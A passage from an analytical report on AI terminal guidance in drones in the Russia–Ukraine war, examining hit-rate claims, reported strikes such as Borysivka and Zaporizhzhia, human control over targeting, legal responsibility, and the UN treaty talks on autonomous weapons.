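Bumblebee is a small quadcopter from a company founded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes one Bumblebee attack near Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A surveillance drone had picked up signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at the edge of the village. Another Ukrainian pilot had attacked twice with ordinary drones, but Russian jammers had stopped both attacks.

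A pilot with the call sign Lipa made the third attempt, with a navigator called Bober beside him. One of the drone's cameras showed the eastern side of a building from high above the village. Bober compared the picture with a digital map and agreed it was the target. Lipa flipped a switch, and the drone began to dive by itself. It lost contact with the two men on the way down but kept the building in view, corrected its heading and speed, and exploded against an outside wall. A second drone filmed the impact. Nobody could tell whether it had hurt any Russian soldiers, but Lipa expected the team to move.

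| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Whether the warehouses were worth attacking | Ukrainian soldiers, from surveillance pictures |
| Which building to hit | Lipa and Bober |
| When to begin the dive | Lipa |
| Course and speed during the dive | Software |
| Whether to break off after the link failed | Nobody could |

The software did not check whether there were soldiers in the building. If a farmer had been sheltering there, the drone would have flown the same course. Whether the strike was lawful therefore depended on what the men knew before Lipa flipped the switch.

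The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module that other manufacturers fit to their drones. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving truck in an enlarged part of the video and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm then tracked the truck while another flew the drone. The pilot alone had judged that the truck was military. Many pilots have to make this judgment from cheap analogue video with poor resolution.

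The pilot can still call off the attack while the radio link works. The New York Times watched a test by NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian maker of guidance modules, in which an unarmed drone chased a company car along farm tracks. The pilot locked on and took his hands off the controls, and the drone dived at the car. At the last moment he steered it away, then repeated the exercise. The test was an easy one, in daylight and with no other traffic. In combat, the pilot could steer the drone away only if the radio link still worked, and crews fit these modules because they expect to lose the link.

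The CSIS report states that operators can override autonomous functions, but also that a locked-on drone proceeds "without a human in the loop". Both are true because the override works only until the drone's link to the operator fails.

### The CSIS figures

Bondar based the report on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Its best-known finding is that terminal guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent. Other figures in the report help to explain why armies want the software:

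- Software that used to recognise targets at 300 metres now does so at about a kilometre in combat, and at up to two kilometres in ideal conditions.
- The Fourth Law's module costs about $50 to $100.
- In 2024 Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, compared with nearly two million drones of all kinds that Ukraine built that year.

If every drone has the same chance of hitting, the average number needed for one hit is one divided by the hit rate. A crew therefore needs five to ten drones on average at a hit rate of 10 to 20 per cent, and about 1.3 to 1.4 at 70 to 80 per cent. CSIS says the number fell from eight or nine drones to one or two, which implies an old hit rate of 11 to 13 per cent, near the bottom of its 10 to 20 per cent range.

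CSIS also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which fits only the top of the old range. Going from 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 is a 3.5- to fourfold improvement, but starting from 10 per cent it would be seven- to eightfold. Front-line operators told CSIS that the success rate is 10 to 15 per cent for most cheap FPV missions and 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots. For a pilot who already hits 40 per cent of the time, 75 per cent is less than double.

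The average number of drones per hit also hides differences between targets. If a vehicle's jammer stops every ordinary drone, sending ten will not produce a hit. At Borysivka, a third ordinary drone would probably have failed for the same reason as the first two. Terminal guidance makes it possible to hit such targets, so the average understates its value against them.

Interviews are good evidence for some of these claims but weaker evidence for a precise rate. People who fly and build drones know why attacks fail, how the software behaves and what it costs, and Bondar spoke to enough of them in different organisations that the improvement is very likely real. According to CSIS, interviewees from several military organisations and companies "agreed" that the figures were correct, but they may all have heard the same numbers from one another, and some interviewees had drones to sell. The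 report does not give the number of launches behind the percentages or how many of the targets had jammers.

A recorded hit does not necessarily disable the target. Operators told CSIS that they expect the drone to land within a "reasonable impact radius", so it will probably strike the tank but not necessarily where the armour is weakest, and the tank might still drive away.

The 80 per cent at the top of CSIS's range had circulated since at least 2024. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters that summer that the hit rate of manually flown drones had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, and predicted that guided ones could reach 80 per cent. CSIS's figure may come from combat records, or it may be a forecast that people came to repeat as if it had been measured.

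The Fourth Law claimed in 2025 that its guidance module produced two to four times as many hits, but Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data. A proper test would randomly assign guided and unguided drones to crews attacking similar targets, and count every launch, including drones that crashed on the way.

### What later figures add

Later reports give a wider range of results. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* summarises a November 2025 Le Monde article about The Fourth Law's module. In trials with one front-line unit, all of the first ten launches hit. The Nemesis brigade then bought 100 modules, and one of its pilots said roughly half of the first 20 combat strikes succeeded. With so few strikes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. The top of that range only just reaches the bottom of CSIS's range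 for drones with terminal guidance, but the whole range is above the 10 to 20 per cent CSIS gives for ordinary drones.

DroneXL (2026) reports a hit rate of over 70 per cent for Schmidt's drones, citing the New York Times investigation. But soldiers and technicians, including a captain in the Khartia brigade, in which Lipa and Bober serve, told the same newspaper that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control. Another soldier told Euromaidan Press that his unit had tried AI targeting and found it "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on uneven ground.

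These accounts can all be right. A good pilot may well fly better than the software while the radio works, but if a jammer cuts the link, the pilot cannot fly at all and even mediocre software will do better. The measured benefit therefore depends heavily on how much jamming the crews face, which makes rates from different parts of the front hard to compare.

The table below converts the rates into numbers of drones and their cost. It assumes, for illustration, that an ordinary drone costs $500 and that guidance adds 10 per cent to the price, the increase The Fourth Law reports.

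| Case | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Misses per hit | Drone cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drone, low CSIS figure | 10% | 10 | 9 | $5,000 |
| Ordinary drone, high CSIS figure | 20% | 5 | 4 | $2,500 |
| Ordinary drone, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2–3.3 | 1–2.3 | $1,000–1,670 |
| Guided drone, first Nemesis strikes | 50% | 2 | 1 | $1,100 |
| Guided drone, low CSIS figure | 70% | 1.4 | 0.4 | $790 |
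| Guided drone, high CSIS figure | 80% | 1.3 | 0.3 | $690 |

A module that adds a tenth to the price of a drone pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by a tenth, for example from 20 to 22 per cent. So an army could have good reason to buy it even if the true improvement were far smaller than CSIS reports. The best pilots are the exception, because the table shows that their strikes without any software can cost the same as the first Nemesis strikes or less.

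### Spiderweb and the spread of terminal guidance

On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spiderweb, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones smuggled close to them in trucks. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency summarising a Business Insider report, Ukraine said that some of the drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a route planned in advance, and that their warheads activated automatically when the drones detected their targets.

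That description does not make clear how much the software chose. If a planner had picked out an aircraft for each drone, this was terminal guidance, but if a drone could attack any bomber it recognised, the software made the final selection. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that month that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, which supports the first possibility. The risk to civilians was probably low in either case, because a bomber parked on a military airfield is one of the easiest targets to judge lawful in advance.

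Terminal guidance was still fairly rare at that point. Bondar told Breaking Defense in March 2025 that 10,000 AI drones might be a considerable undercount. She estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year, or about a million. Deliveries from one manufacturer, NORDA, suggest that the total fell well short. It had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of 2025, five times the number of drones in the 2024 order but only about 5 percent of a million. Other companies sold modules too, but the New York Times still found drones under full human control far more common, and those drones caused most battlefield wounds.

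The Ukrainian state has encouraged units to use these guided drones. Units earn points for confirmed hits and spend them on equipment, and destroying a target with one of these drones earns an extra point, worth about 10,000 hryvnias of equipment, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. In the same article, from September 2025, The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, predicted that most front-line drones would have similar guidance systems within six to nine months.

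Use of terminal guidance grew quickly in 2026. The Fourth Law's module spread from about 20 Ukrainian brigades in November 2025 to more than 50 units, by the company's count in razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. Ukraine's drone forces had received tens of thousands of Bumblebees by April, according to *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). But software that takes over from a jammed pilot was probably not yet standard in the National Guard in September. If 70 per cent of the Guard's drones trailed a cable that month, no more than 30 per cent relied on radio and could lose their pilot to jamming.

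The software has also moved to larger drones that fly much further. Trench Art dates the software's first large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and on fixed-wing "middle strike" drones to 2026. One of these is Hornet, which Schmidt's company also makes. In May 2026, a Ukrainian corps flew one over the edge of occupied Mariupol, more than 100 kilometres from any Ukrainian position, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). No practical cable is likely to reach that far. A Hornet can also lose its satellite link by diving steeply, as Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, explained in the August report that UNIAN summarises.

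Zhluktenko added that every system in the field still had a person in the loop to a considerable extent. Iryna Terekh, who runs the Ukrainian drone and missile maker Fire Point, told UNN in September that a human should make the final decision (*Without GPS and constant communication*). McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that Russia and Ukraine have both fielded drones that use AI to recognise targets and steer towards them.

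### Whether the operator is still in control

At Borysivka, two people studied a particular building, and one of them started the attack moments before impact. This meets even the demand of Peter Asaro, vice chair of Stop Killer Robots, for a human decision close in time to each attack. When Asaro talked to the New York Times about the drones in Ukraine, he drew the moral line at weapons that select targets autonomously. A drone that finishes a dive onto a building its crew picked does not select its own target.

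Many ordinary weapons, including bullets and artillery shells, also cannot be recalled once fired. A shell fired at a distant target may be in the air for half a minute or more. The gunner has usually never seen the target, whereas a drone pilot has just looked at it on a screen. If an army would otherwise use artillery, a drone with terminal guidance gives its soldiers more recent information about the target and causes a much smaller explosion.

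Better guidance also means fewer stray weapons. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, between five and six drones miss for every one that hits, compared with one miss for every three hits at 75 per cent. A jammed drone crashes somewhere its pilot did not choose, and if it does not explode, it may injure whoever finds it. Some come down in empty fields, but fewer misses could save lives in villages.

The objection is that a decision to attack can become wrong after the pilot has made it. Suppose a pilot locks onto a military truck on an open road, the link fails, and a family's car then pulls up beside the truck. The pilot may see the car if another drone is filming, but cannot call off the attack, even though the rule on precautions may require it. The drone continues towards the truck because its software tracks the truck without assessing what is next to it.

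The danger grows with the distance a drone flies under software control. Le Monde put the range of The Fourth Law's module at 400 to 500 metres in 2025, while DroneXL (2026) reports that a drone with a guidance module from the same company can lock on from 1,000 metres. NORDA extended its range from 400 to 2,000 metres by the summer of 2025. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, during which a pedestrian walks about 25 metres. It takes 72 seconds to cover two kilometres, enough time for the pedestrian to walk 100 metres or for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel a kilometre. Locking on from farther away lets the pilot hand over control before the drone reaches the jammer, but the pilot's picture of the scene is older by the time the drone arrives.

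Velhan reports that drone crews use The Fourth Law's module against soldiers as well as equipment. If a soldier raises his hands towards a piloted drone, the pilot may notice and turn away. Once the software has locked on and the link has gone, nobody can accept a surrender, whether from a targeted soldier or from the crew of a targeted tank or gun.

Even if jamming makes it infeasible to recall a drone, as defenders of terminal guidance can argue, designers have other ways to stop an attack. Origin Robotics, a Latvian company that supplies Ukraine, makes an interceptor drone that destroys itself if its link breaks. That works for a drone that is expected to keep its link. If a drone meant to attack a vehicle with a jammer followed the same rule, the jammer would protect the vehicle almost perfectly, so no army under attack is likely to accept the rule everywhere. Software that broke off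 the attack when a civilian appeared would be a better compromise, but it would have to tell civilians from soldiers. An engineer in the Nemesis brigade told Le Monde that even recognising soldiers on foot with confidence was extremely difficult without advanced optics.

Fibre-optic drones most weaken the argument that jamming makes terminal guidance necessary, because they resist jamming and their pilots can still turn them away in the last second. The Red Cross says commanders may have to prefer a weapon they can stop. That suggests a unit with both kinds should use fibre-optic drones near civilians when the target is within reach of the cable, and save terminal guidance for open country. The cable is too short for targets as far away as Mariupol, so the decision to launch has to depend on how likely civilians are to appear.

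With terminal guidance, a person still selects the target but no longer supervises the attack. The pilot gives up little control when the lock lasts a few seconds on a gun in an empty field, but much more when it lasts over a minute on a truck in traffic, even though the pilot's decision is the same. Limits on distance and surroundings would therefore protect civilians better than only requiring a person to mark the target. McAuliffe worries that battlefield incentives will override human judgements about civilians and proportional force, and Ukraine creates one such incentive by awarding an extra point for a guided kill.

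### When the software has to find the target again

The drone attacks the target the operator chose only if the software keeps following the right object. A truck may disappear behind trees and come out beside two others of the same model, and the software then has to work out which one it was following. If it picks the wrong one, the drone attacks a truck that nobody marked. NORDA's test used a single car in open fields, so it could not show how often this happens.

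An expert whom UNN interviewed in September described a further step, in which an operator guides the drone to the target area and, if contact fails, the drone searches for and identifies the target by itself. The software is then choosing between objects, even if the operator had a particular one in mind. The expert warned that an error on a long autonomous flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

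Software increasingly finds the target first, too. Hornet compares what its camera sees with stored pictures of military equipment, ranks what it finds, and offers the operator a target to confirm, according to The Insider's *General AI*. In October 2026, a soldier quoted by Martyshchenko and a colleague at Radio Svoboda praised an AI system for spotting targets a kilometre away that the pilot might not see, and for marking them with a square. A pilot who approves a target without being able to make out the object inside the square is relying on the software's identification. The volunteers in Holbrook's experiment were in a similar position, since they could not check what the robot told them and usually deferred to it.

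Accounts differ on what a Hornet does when its link breaks. The Insider writes that it selects a target and attacks on its own. Zhluktenko says it finishes an attack on a target that the operator has already locked. A source close to the manufacturer told Rozouvan, in an article about Bumblebee, that the company does not support fully autonomous target selection. The Insider gives no source for its claim and may have confused selecting a target with finishing an attack on one the operator selected. If The Insider is right, a pilot who loses contact with a Hornet over a busy road does not know which vehicle it will hit, and the drone is an autonomous weapon for the rest of that flight.

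## The 2024 Ukrainian test and the Zaporizhzhia strike of July 2026

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had once flown to a stretch of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and attacked whatever they found there. Less than a month later, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded, mostly from wreckage, that software had picked the drone's final target. These are the two strongest public reports of people killed by drones that chose their own targets, though the Bakhmut report rests on Kokhanovskyy's account alone.

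### Ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode"

Kokhanovskyy spoke at a press event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy. According to Glavcom, a Ukrainian news site that summarised New Scientist's article, the quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator" mode. In this mode they searched a set part of the front and attacked anything their recognition software picked out. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed", Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

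Ukrainian pilots then flew other drones over the area to check the results. Kokhanovskyy summed them up as "a couple of soldiers, one truck", and said nobody had used the technology on a large scale since.

If he is right, the quadcopters were autonomous weapons under the US directive, the UN expert group's text and the ICRC's definition. They also selected people as targets, which the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want to prohibit outright. The crew chose the area and the moment of launch, and their information about the area was at least ten minutes old when the search began.

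There is no video of the attack. The later flights could show bodies and a wrecked truck, but artillery and piloted drones were also killing soldiers on that front, and the published accounts mention no pictures from just before the test that would rule those causes out. The accounts also don't explain what happened to most of the ten drones. If each soldier and the truck were hit by one drone, the other seven missed, failed or hit something that nobody has described. Three hits from ten launches would be well below the 70 to 80 per cent hit rate that CSIS gives for terminal guidance, although with terminal guidance a person has already found the target.

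It is also unclear how Kokhanovskyy knows what happened. According to Glavnoe, another Ukrainian news site, he was not at the test, and a unit he did not name carried it out. RBC-Ukraine reports that Aero Center had no part in it. But Niles, in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, calls the quadcopters "his aircraft" and says his company sent the drones that checked the area. If the Ukrainian sites are right, Kokhanovskyy was repeating what others had told him.

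Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker speaking at a publicity event, had a reason to impress his audience. His company is developing ALITA, a battery of 64 interceptor drones that two people could run. But ALITA leaves the final order to an operator, so a story about drones without operators is an odd way to advertise it. He also specified the mode in which the crew launched the drones, the one fact that investigators in Libya could not establish. Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions about the test, Niles reports.

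The date is uncertain too. Tom's Hardware and Niles put the test in 2024, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) narrows this to the middle of the year. Glavcom, however, places it during "the Ukrainian counteroffensive". Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in the summer and autumn of 2023, and by mid-2024 its troops were defending Chasiv Yar against a Russian advance. RBC-Ukraine writes of "one of the counteroffensives", which could mean a local counterattack in 2024. Alternatively, "two years ago" may have loosely meant closer to three. None of the accounts gives a unit name or an exact day, either of which would settle the question.

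Kokhanovskyy's boast that everything in the area would be dead also raises a legal problem. Even if the search area held only enemy soldiers, nothing in his description suggests the software could have spared the wounded or anyone trying to surrender. RBC-Ukraine lists attacks on friendly troops and civilian sites among the risks that have kept such tests rare. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, told New Scientist that keeping a person in control is still more effective militarily, as well as more ethical.

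### What Ukraine permits

Ukraine's defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, according to Glavcom. Officials at the press event said that a person must identify and confirm the target, while AI can help with everything before that. RBC-Ukraine and Small Wars Journal report a broader ban on any use of AI in the final stage. That cannot be literally true, because tens of thousands of Ukrainian drones use terminal guidance.

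Major Danylo Polozhukhno, an officer in a Ukrainian drone unit that took no part in the test, said that drones can lock onto a target and follow it over the last metres, but that a person gives the order to strike. He told New Scientist that his unit does not use drones that select and attack targets without an operator.

None of these accounts quotes or dates the ministry's rule, so the test may have broken the rule, had special permission or come before it. The government may also loosen the rule, since Kokhanovskyy said it was discussing this with defence companies.

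Ukraine has since run other tests of the same kind. Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister for the first half of 2026, said that the armed forces were testing AI systems that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza's *NYT*, a summary of the New York Times investigation into the Zaporizhzhia strike, adds that nobody has reported deaths from these attacks. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* rules out only civilian casualties, so soldiers may have been killed. The Crimean tests are hard to reconcile with the ministry's rule unless the rule exempts trials or certain targets, such as radars.

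Fedorov wanted to go much further. In an interview with the New York Times, reprinted in Bulgarian by Dnes.bg, he compared autonomous weapons to nuclear weapons and argued that countries with them would be safe. Some Ukrainian commanders thought his plans ignored conditions in the trenches. President Zelenskyy dismissed him on 17 July, according to Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones*, which also reports his prediction that the war will become drones fighting drones.

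Ukrainian officials and companies use "autonomous" for very different things. *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds*, a Censor.NET report, describes a system that automates 95 per cent of an interception, but an operator still selects the incoming Shahed attack drone and orders the strike. Software from another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, lets a drone search for a stationary target such as an oil tank and hit it without human control, according to Digi24's Romanian article *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*. Ukrainian investigators later described Russian software that does almost the same with propane tanks.

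### The attack on Zaporizhzhia's petrol stations

Zaporizhzhia is less than 20 kilometres from the front. On the morning of 6 July 2026, Ivan Fedorov, the regional governor (not the former minister), announced that Russian forces were attacking petrol stations in the city, Censor.NET reported. The toll rose through the day from three injured to one dead and ten injured, and then to two dead and nine injured. A third death brought the number killed to three. The New York Times later named them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

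This attack was one of a series. *Russia Launches 151 Drones, Bombs Ukraine Overnight, Kills 3* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reported strikes on petrol stations in southeastern Ukraine on 1 July. Another strike on a station in Zaporizhzhia killed one person and injured three on 9 July, according to DSnews. Someone on the Russian side had evidently decided to attack petrol stations, whatever guided each drone.

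The New York Times investigation, published in August, relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from Zaporizhzhia. They believe the fatal drone was a version of the Molniya, a cheap plywood aircraft with a range of up to 40 kilometres that a pilot normally flies by radio.

In their reconstruction, Russian operators programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station and loaded pictures of the terrain, which it could compare with its camera view to stay on course. Near the station, software searched the camera picture for types of object it was trained to recognise, probably propane tanks. The software chose one and steered the drone towards it, but the drone hit the wall of a neighbouring building on the way and exploded.

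On this account, people chose the city, the station and the type of object, and the software chose the individual tank. The drone killed the three people when it missed the tank. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of AI incidents. Its entry on the strike, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), is a summary labelled as AI-generated and attributes the choice of station to the drone, stating that it "independently selected and struck a gas station".

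Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on how precisely its operators defined the target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that they directed it toward a specific station. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says they sent it to the "general vicinity" of the station. If the operators treated the whole station as the target, the software only decided which part of it to hit, much as a homing missile may steer for a ship's engine room. The drone could then count as semi-autonomous under the US directive, and the UN text might not cover it. But if they sent it to find any propane tank in the neighbourhood, it fits both definitions of an autonomous weapon. Headlines that call the drone "fully autonomous" do not make this distinction.

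### How strong the evidence is

| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antennas on the recovered drones | Nobody was flying them by radio | A fixed route to set coordinates, or control through a fibre-optic cable | Good evidence of no radio pilot, weak evidence of target selection |
| No radio signals from the group of about six that included the fatal drone | No drone was sending video to a pilot | The same as above, or a signal that Ukrainian receivers missed | Similar, but it concerns the fatal flight itself |
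| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone had enough computing power to recognise objects | The computer was only comparing terrain pictures to navigate | Weak by itself |
| Readable code listing types of target | The software could look for objects and attack them | The operators had not switched this function on for the flight | The best evidence, but only Ukrainian experts are known to have examined it |
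| Mostly intact wreckage of two other drones | Similar drones carried this equipment | The fatal drone carried something different | Strong for those two drones, indirect for the fatal one |

The missing antennas and the radio silence are weak evidence of who selected the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* makes this point about the antennas, since a drone can follow a programmed route to its end without choosing a target. Russia is also testing a Molniya that its pilot controls through a glass fibre, and that drone would emit no radio signal either. Fibre control is a less likely explanation, because investigators would probably have noticed a spool of cable in the wreckage.

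Nvidia examined the newspaper's photographs of the computer and confirmed that it was a Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars. The company does not sell the module in Russia but cannot track resales. Nvidia confirmed only what the hardware was, and no body outside Ukraine is known to have confirmed any other part of the finding. Ukrainian intelligence also reported finding a Jetson Orin in a quite different weapon, Russia's S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile.

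The case for target selection therefore depends on the code. The module's data was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said they could see from it which objects the system had learned to recognise and attack. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need a list of targets to recognise. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the system as a programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track particular objects.

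Reports differ on which drone the code came from. Meduza says the readable module was in "the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", and Gizmodo also reports that officials recovered the computer from the fatal drone's debris. The Insider mentions computers only in the wreckage of other drones. New York Times reporters saw two unexploded drones, which Rzeczpospolita says came from earlier attacks. Meduza notes that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the article.

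Even code from the right drone would show only what its software could do. A flight log could show what the software did on 6 July, but no account mentions one. The miss makes it harder to tell whether the drone dived at a propane tank or flew to a set point, because hitting the wall would cause the same damage either way.

A drone that Ukraine shot down over Zaporizhzhia a few days later provides some support. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) describes a Molniya with a camera and an onboard computer but no control antenna. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that it also carried a second detonation circuit, which would destroy the drone if someone opened the top cover. The circuit suggests that Russia wanted to keep what was inside secret, which makes the lack of encryption more surprising. It may also help explain why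 so few intact computers are available to study.

Russia has not publicly acknowledged the strike. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia module the "best evidence" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. In Rzeczpospolita's account, her judgement about the deaths was conditional on the findings being confirmed. The Insider reports her judgement without that condition. By October, the Ukrainian news site LB.ua was stating without qualification, in its introduction to an interview, that analysis of the wreckage had shown that the drone chose its own target.

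Russia was probably sending drones to Zaporizhzhia with software that could select propane tanks. It is somewhat less certain that the drone that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii was using this software when it crashed. An outside laboratory could reduce that uncertainty by copying the module's memory, matching it to the fatal drone and checking whether the target list was active. But Ukraine may prefer to keep the code secret while it works out how to fool the software with decoys.

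### V2U and MS001

Before the Zaporizhzhia attacks, Ukrainian officials had described Russian drones that select their own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence agency disclosed one called V2U, which also carries a Jetson Orin. According to International Business Times, it navigates by comparing live camera pictures with stored photographs of the terrain, probably because Ukrainian jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable. Most of its parts are Chinese, but it also has a Sony light sensor, a Swiss microcontroller and an Intel wireless adapter. The adapter gives V2U some means of communicating by radio, which the drones from Zaporizhzhia lacked.

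Ukrainian air defences intercepted a different drone, the MS001, in the northeastern Sumy region. Its Jetson Orin can perform 67 trillion operations a second, according to a Ukrainian major general. That is more than enough to recognise objects in video, but it does not show what program was running.

Both reports came from one side in the war and described what captured equipment could do. Neither linked a drone to a particular death. They make the findings from Zaporizhzhia more plausible because they show Russia putting similar computers into several aircraft, and Rzeczpospolita reports that Russia was also testing V2U around Zaporizhzhia. Ukraine says the tests of autonomous drones there began in May, two months before the fatal strike.

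### Who answers for the strike

A petrol station is a civilian object unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that the station is civilian. Russia could argue that Ukrainian army vehicles refuel in Zaporizhzhia, but none of the reports mentions military vehicles at this station. Even if soldiers had been using it, setting off propane tanks in a city during the day would be very hard to justify as proportionate.

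If the investigators are right, the people who programmed the destination directed an attack at a civilian object. Doing so deliberately is a war crime, even if software then chose between the tanks. The crash into the neighbouring building does not excuse the attackers either. The ICRC considers an attack to begin when someone activates the weapon, and by that standard this one was already unlawful when the drone took off.

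Strikes on many stations over at least nine days suggest a plan, so responsibility would extend beyond the launch crew to whoever ordered it and to commanders who knew of it and did nothing. The engineers would be easier to hold responsible than those in Sparrow's example of a machine that nobody can control. If the investigators have read the code correctly, somebody deliberately trained the drone to recognise propane tanks, which are civilian objects in most of the places where it would find them. A prosecutor would still need to show that the engineers knew how the armed forces would use the drone, since military bases can also have fuel tanks.

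Small Wars Journal raises the question of who should be held responsible when a drone selects its own target. The question is much easier here than in general, because people chose the station. It would be harder if they had sent the drone to a military fuel depot and the software had picked a tank behind a nearby house, because the order could then have been lawful.

Ukrainian authorities opened a criminal case over the 6 July attack for a violation of the laws of war involving intentional killing, according to the Ukrainian site Irtafax. They have difficulty identifying the people involved. Preliminary Ukrainian assessments name Russia's 50th Varyag Unmanned Systems Brigade as the main operator of the AI version of the Molniya, working alongside the Rubicon drone unit. That is not enough to convict anyone, and any records of who entered the destination are probably on Russian computers.

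The choice of destination also did more than the software to cause the deaths. If the operators had sent the same drone to an ammunition store outside the city, these three people would almost certainly have survived. If a pilot had flown it to the same destination instead, it would still have dived at a petrol station with people nearby. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, The Fourth Law's founder, told NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that a human always decides how to use a tool. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it fits this case.

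Autonomy may still have contributed in two ways. First, a drone without a radio link cannot be jammed, while an ordinary Molniya on the same mission might have lost contact and come down elsewhere. Irtafax reports that Ukrainian gun crews and jamming units stopped 58 drones over Zaporizhzhia in a day, including Molniyas. Second, a pilot might have seen people and turned away, or steered clear of the building. But a pilot willing to attack a working petrol station might not have turned away, and one who missed the wall and hit a propane tank could have killed more people.

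The UN's human rights monitors verified at least 437 civilian deaths in Ukraine that July, 111 of them from short-range drones, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN mission reports highest monthly number of civilian deaths and injuries* (2026). The three people killed at the petrol station make up less than 1 per cent of that total. A rule requiring a person to select every target would not have changed most of that month's attacks on civilians, because people had already selected those targets.

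### The competing claims to be first

Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) records New Scientist's headline that fully autonomous drones had killed soldiers for the first time. Small Wars Journal called the test the first publicly reported case "if confirmed". OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), another AI-generated entry, called it the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. Nobody had confirmed it, and the entry gives no evidence beyond what Kokhanovskyy had said.

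The claims about Zaporizhzhia are narrower. Bondar's concerns civilians killed by a Russian drone with such a system. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Gizmodo limits the claim to civilians in this war. All of these could be true alongside New Scientist's headline, because that headline is about Russian soldiers killed by Ukrainian drones.

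The UN report on Libya in 2020 might describe an earlier case, but it documents no death from a drone that chose its target. Kokhanovskyy's account is therefore the earliest direct claim that a camera-guided drone killed people it had selected by itself. The wreckage from Zaporizhzhia provides better evidence of the software and clearer evidence of who died. But in the reconstruction the drone was aiming at a propane tank, so even if the reconstruction is entirely correct, the software did not select any of the people the drone killed.

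The claim to be first also depends on counting only drones that use AI. Landmines, which the ICRC counts as autonomous weapons, killed soldiers in the American Civil War.

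## The treaty talks at the United Nations, 2013 to 2026

Governments already regulate landmines through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. In November 2013 its parties agreed to use the CCW to discuss autonomous weapons too. By 2026 they had agreed on a description of the weapons and a list of principles, but not on a new treaty.

### How the convention works

The CCW itself bans very little. It is a framework to which governments attach protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) mentions the protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Each government chooses which protocols to accept, so a new one on autonomous weapons would bind only the countries that ratified it.

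The 128 parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if none of them objects. A single party can block the opening of negotiations, a sentence in a draft, or the finished protocol.

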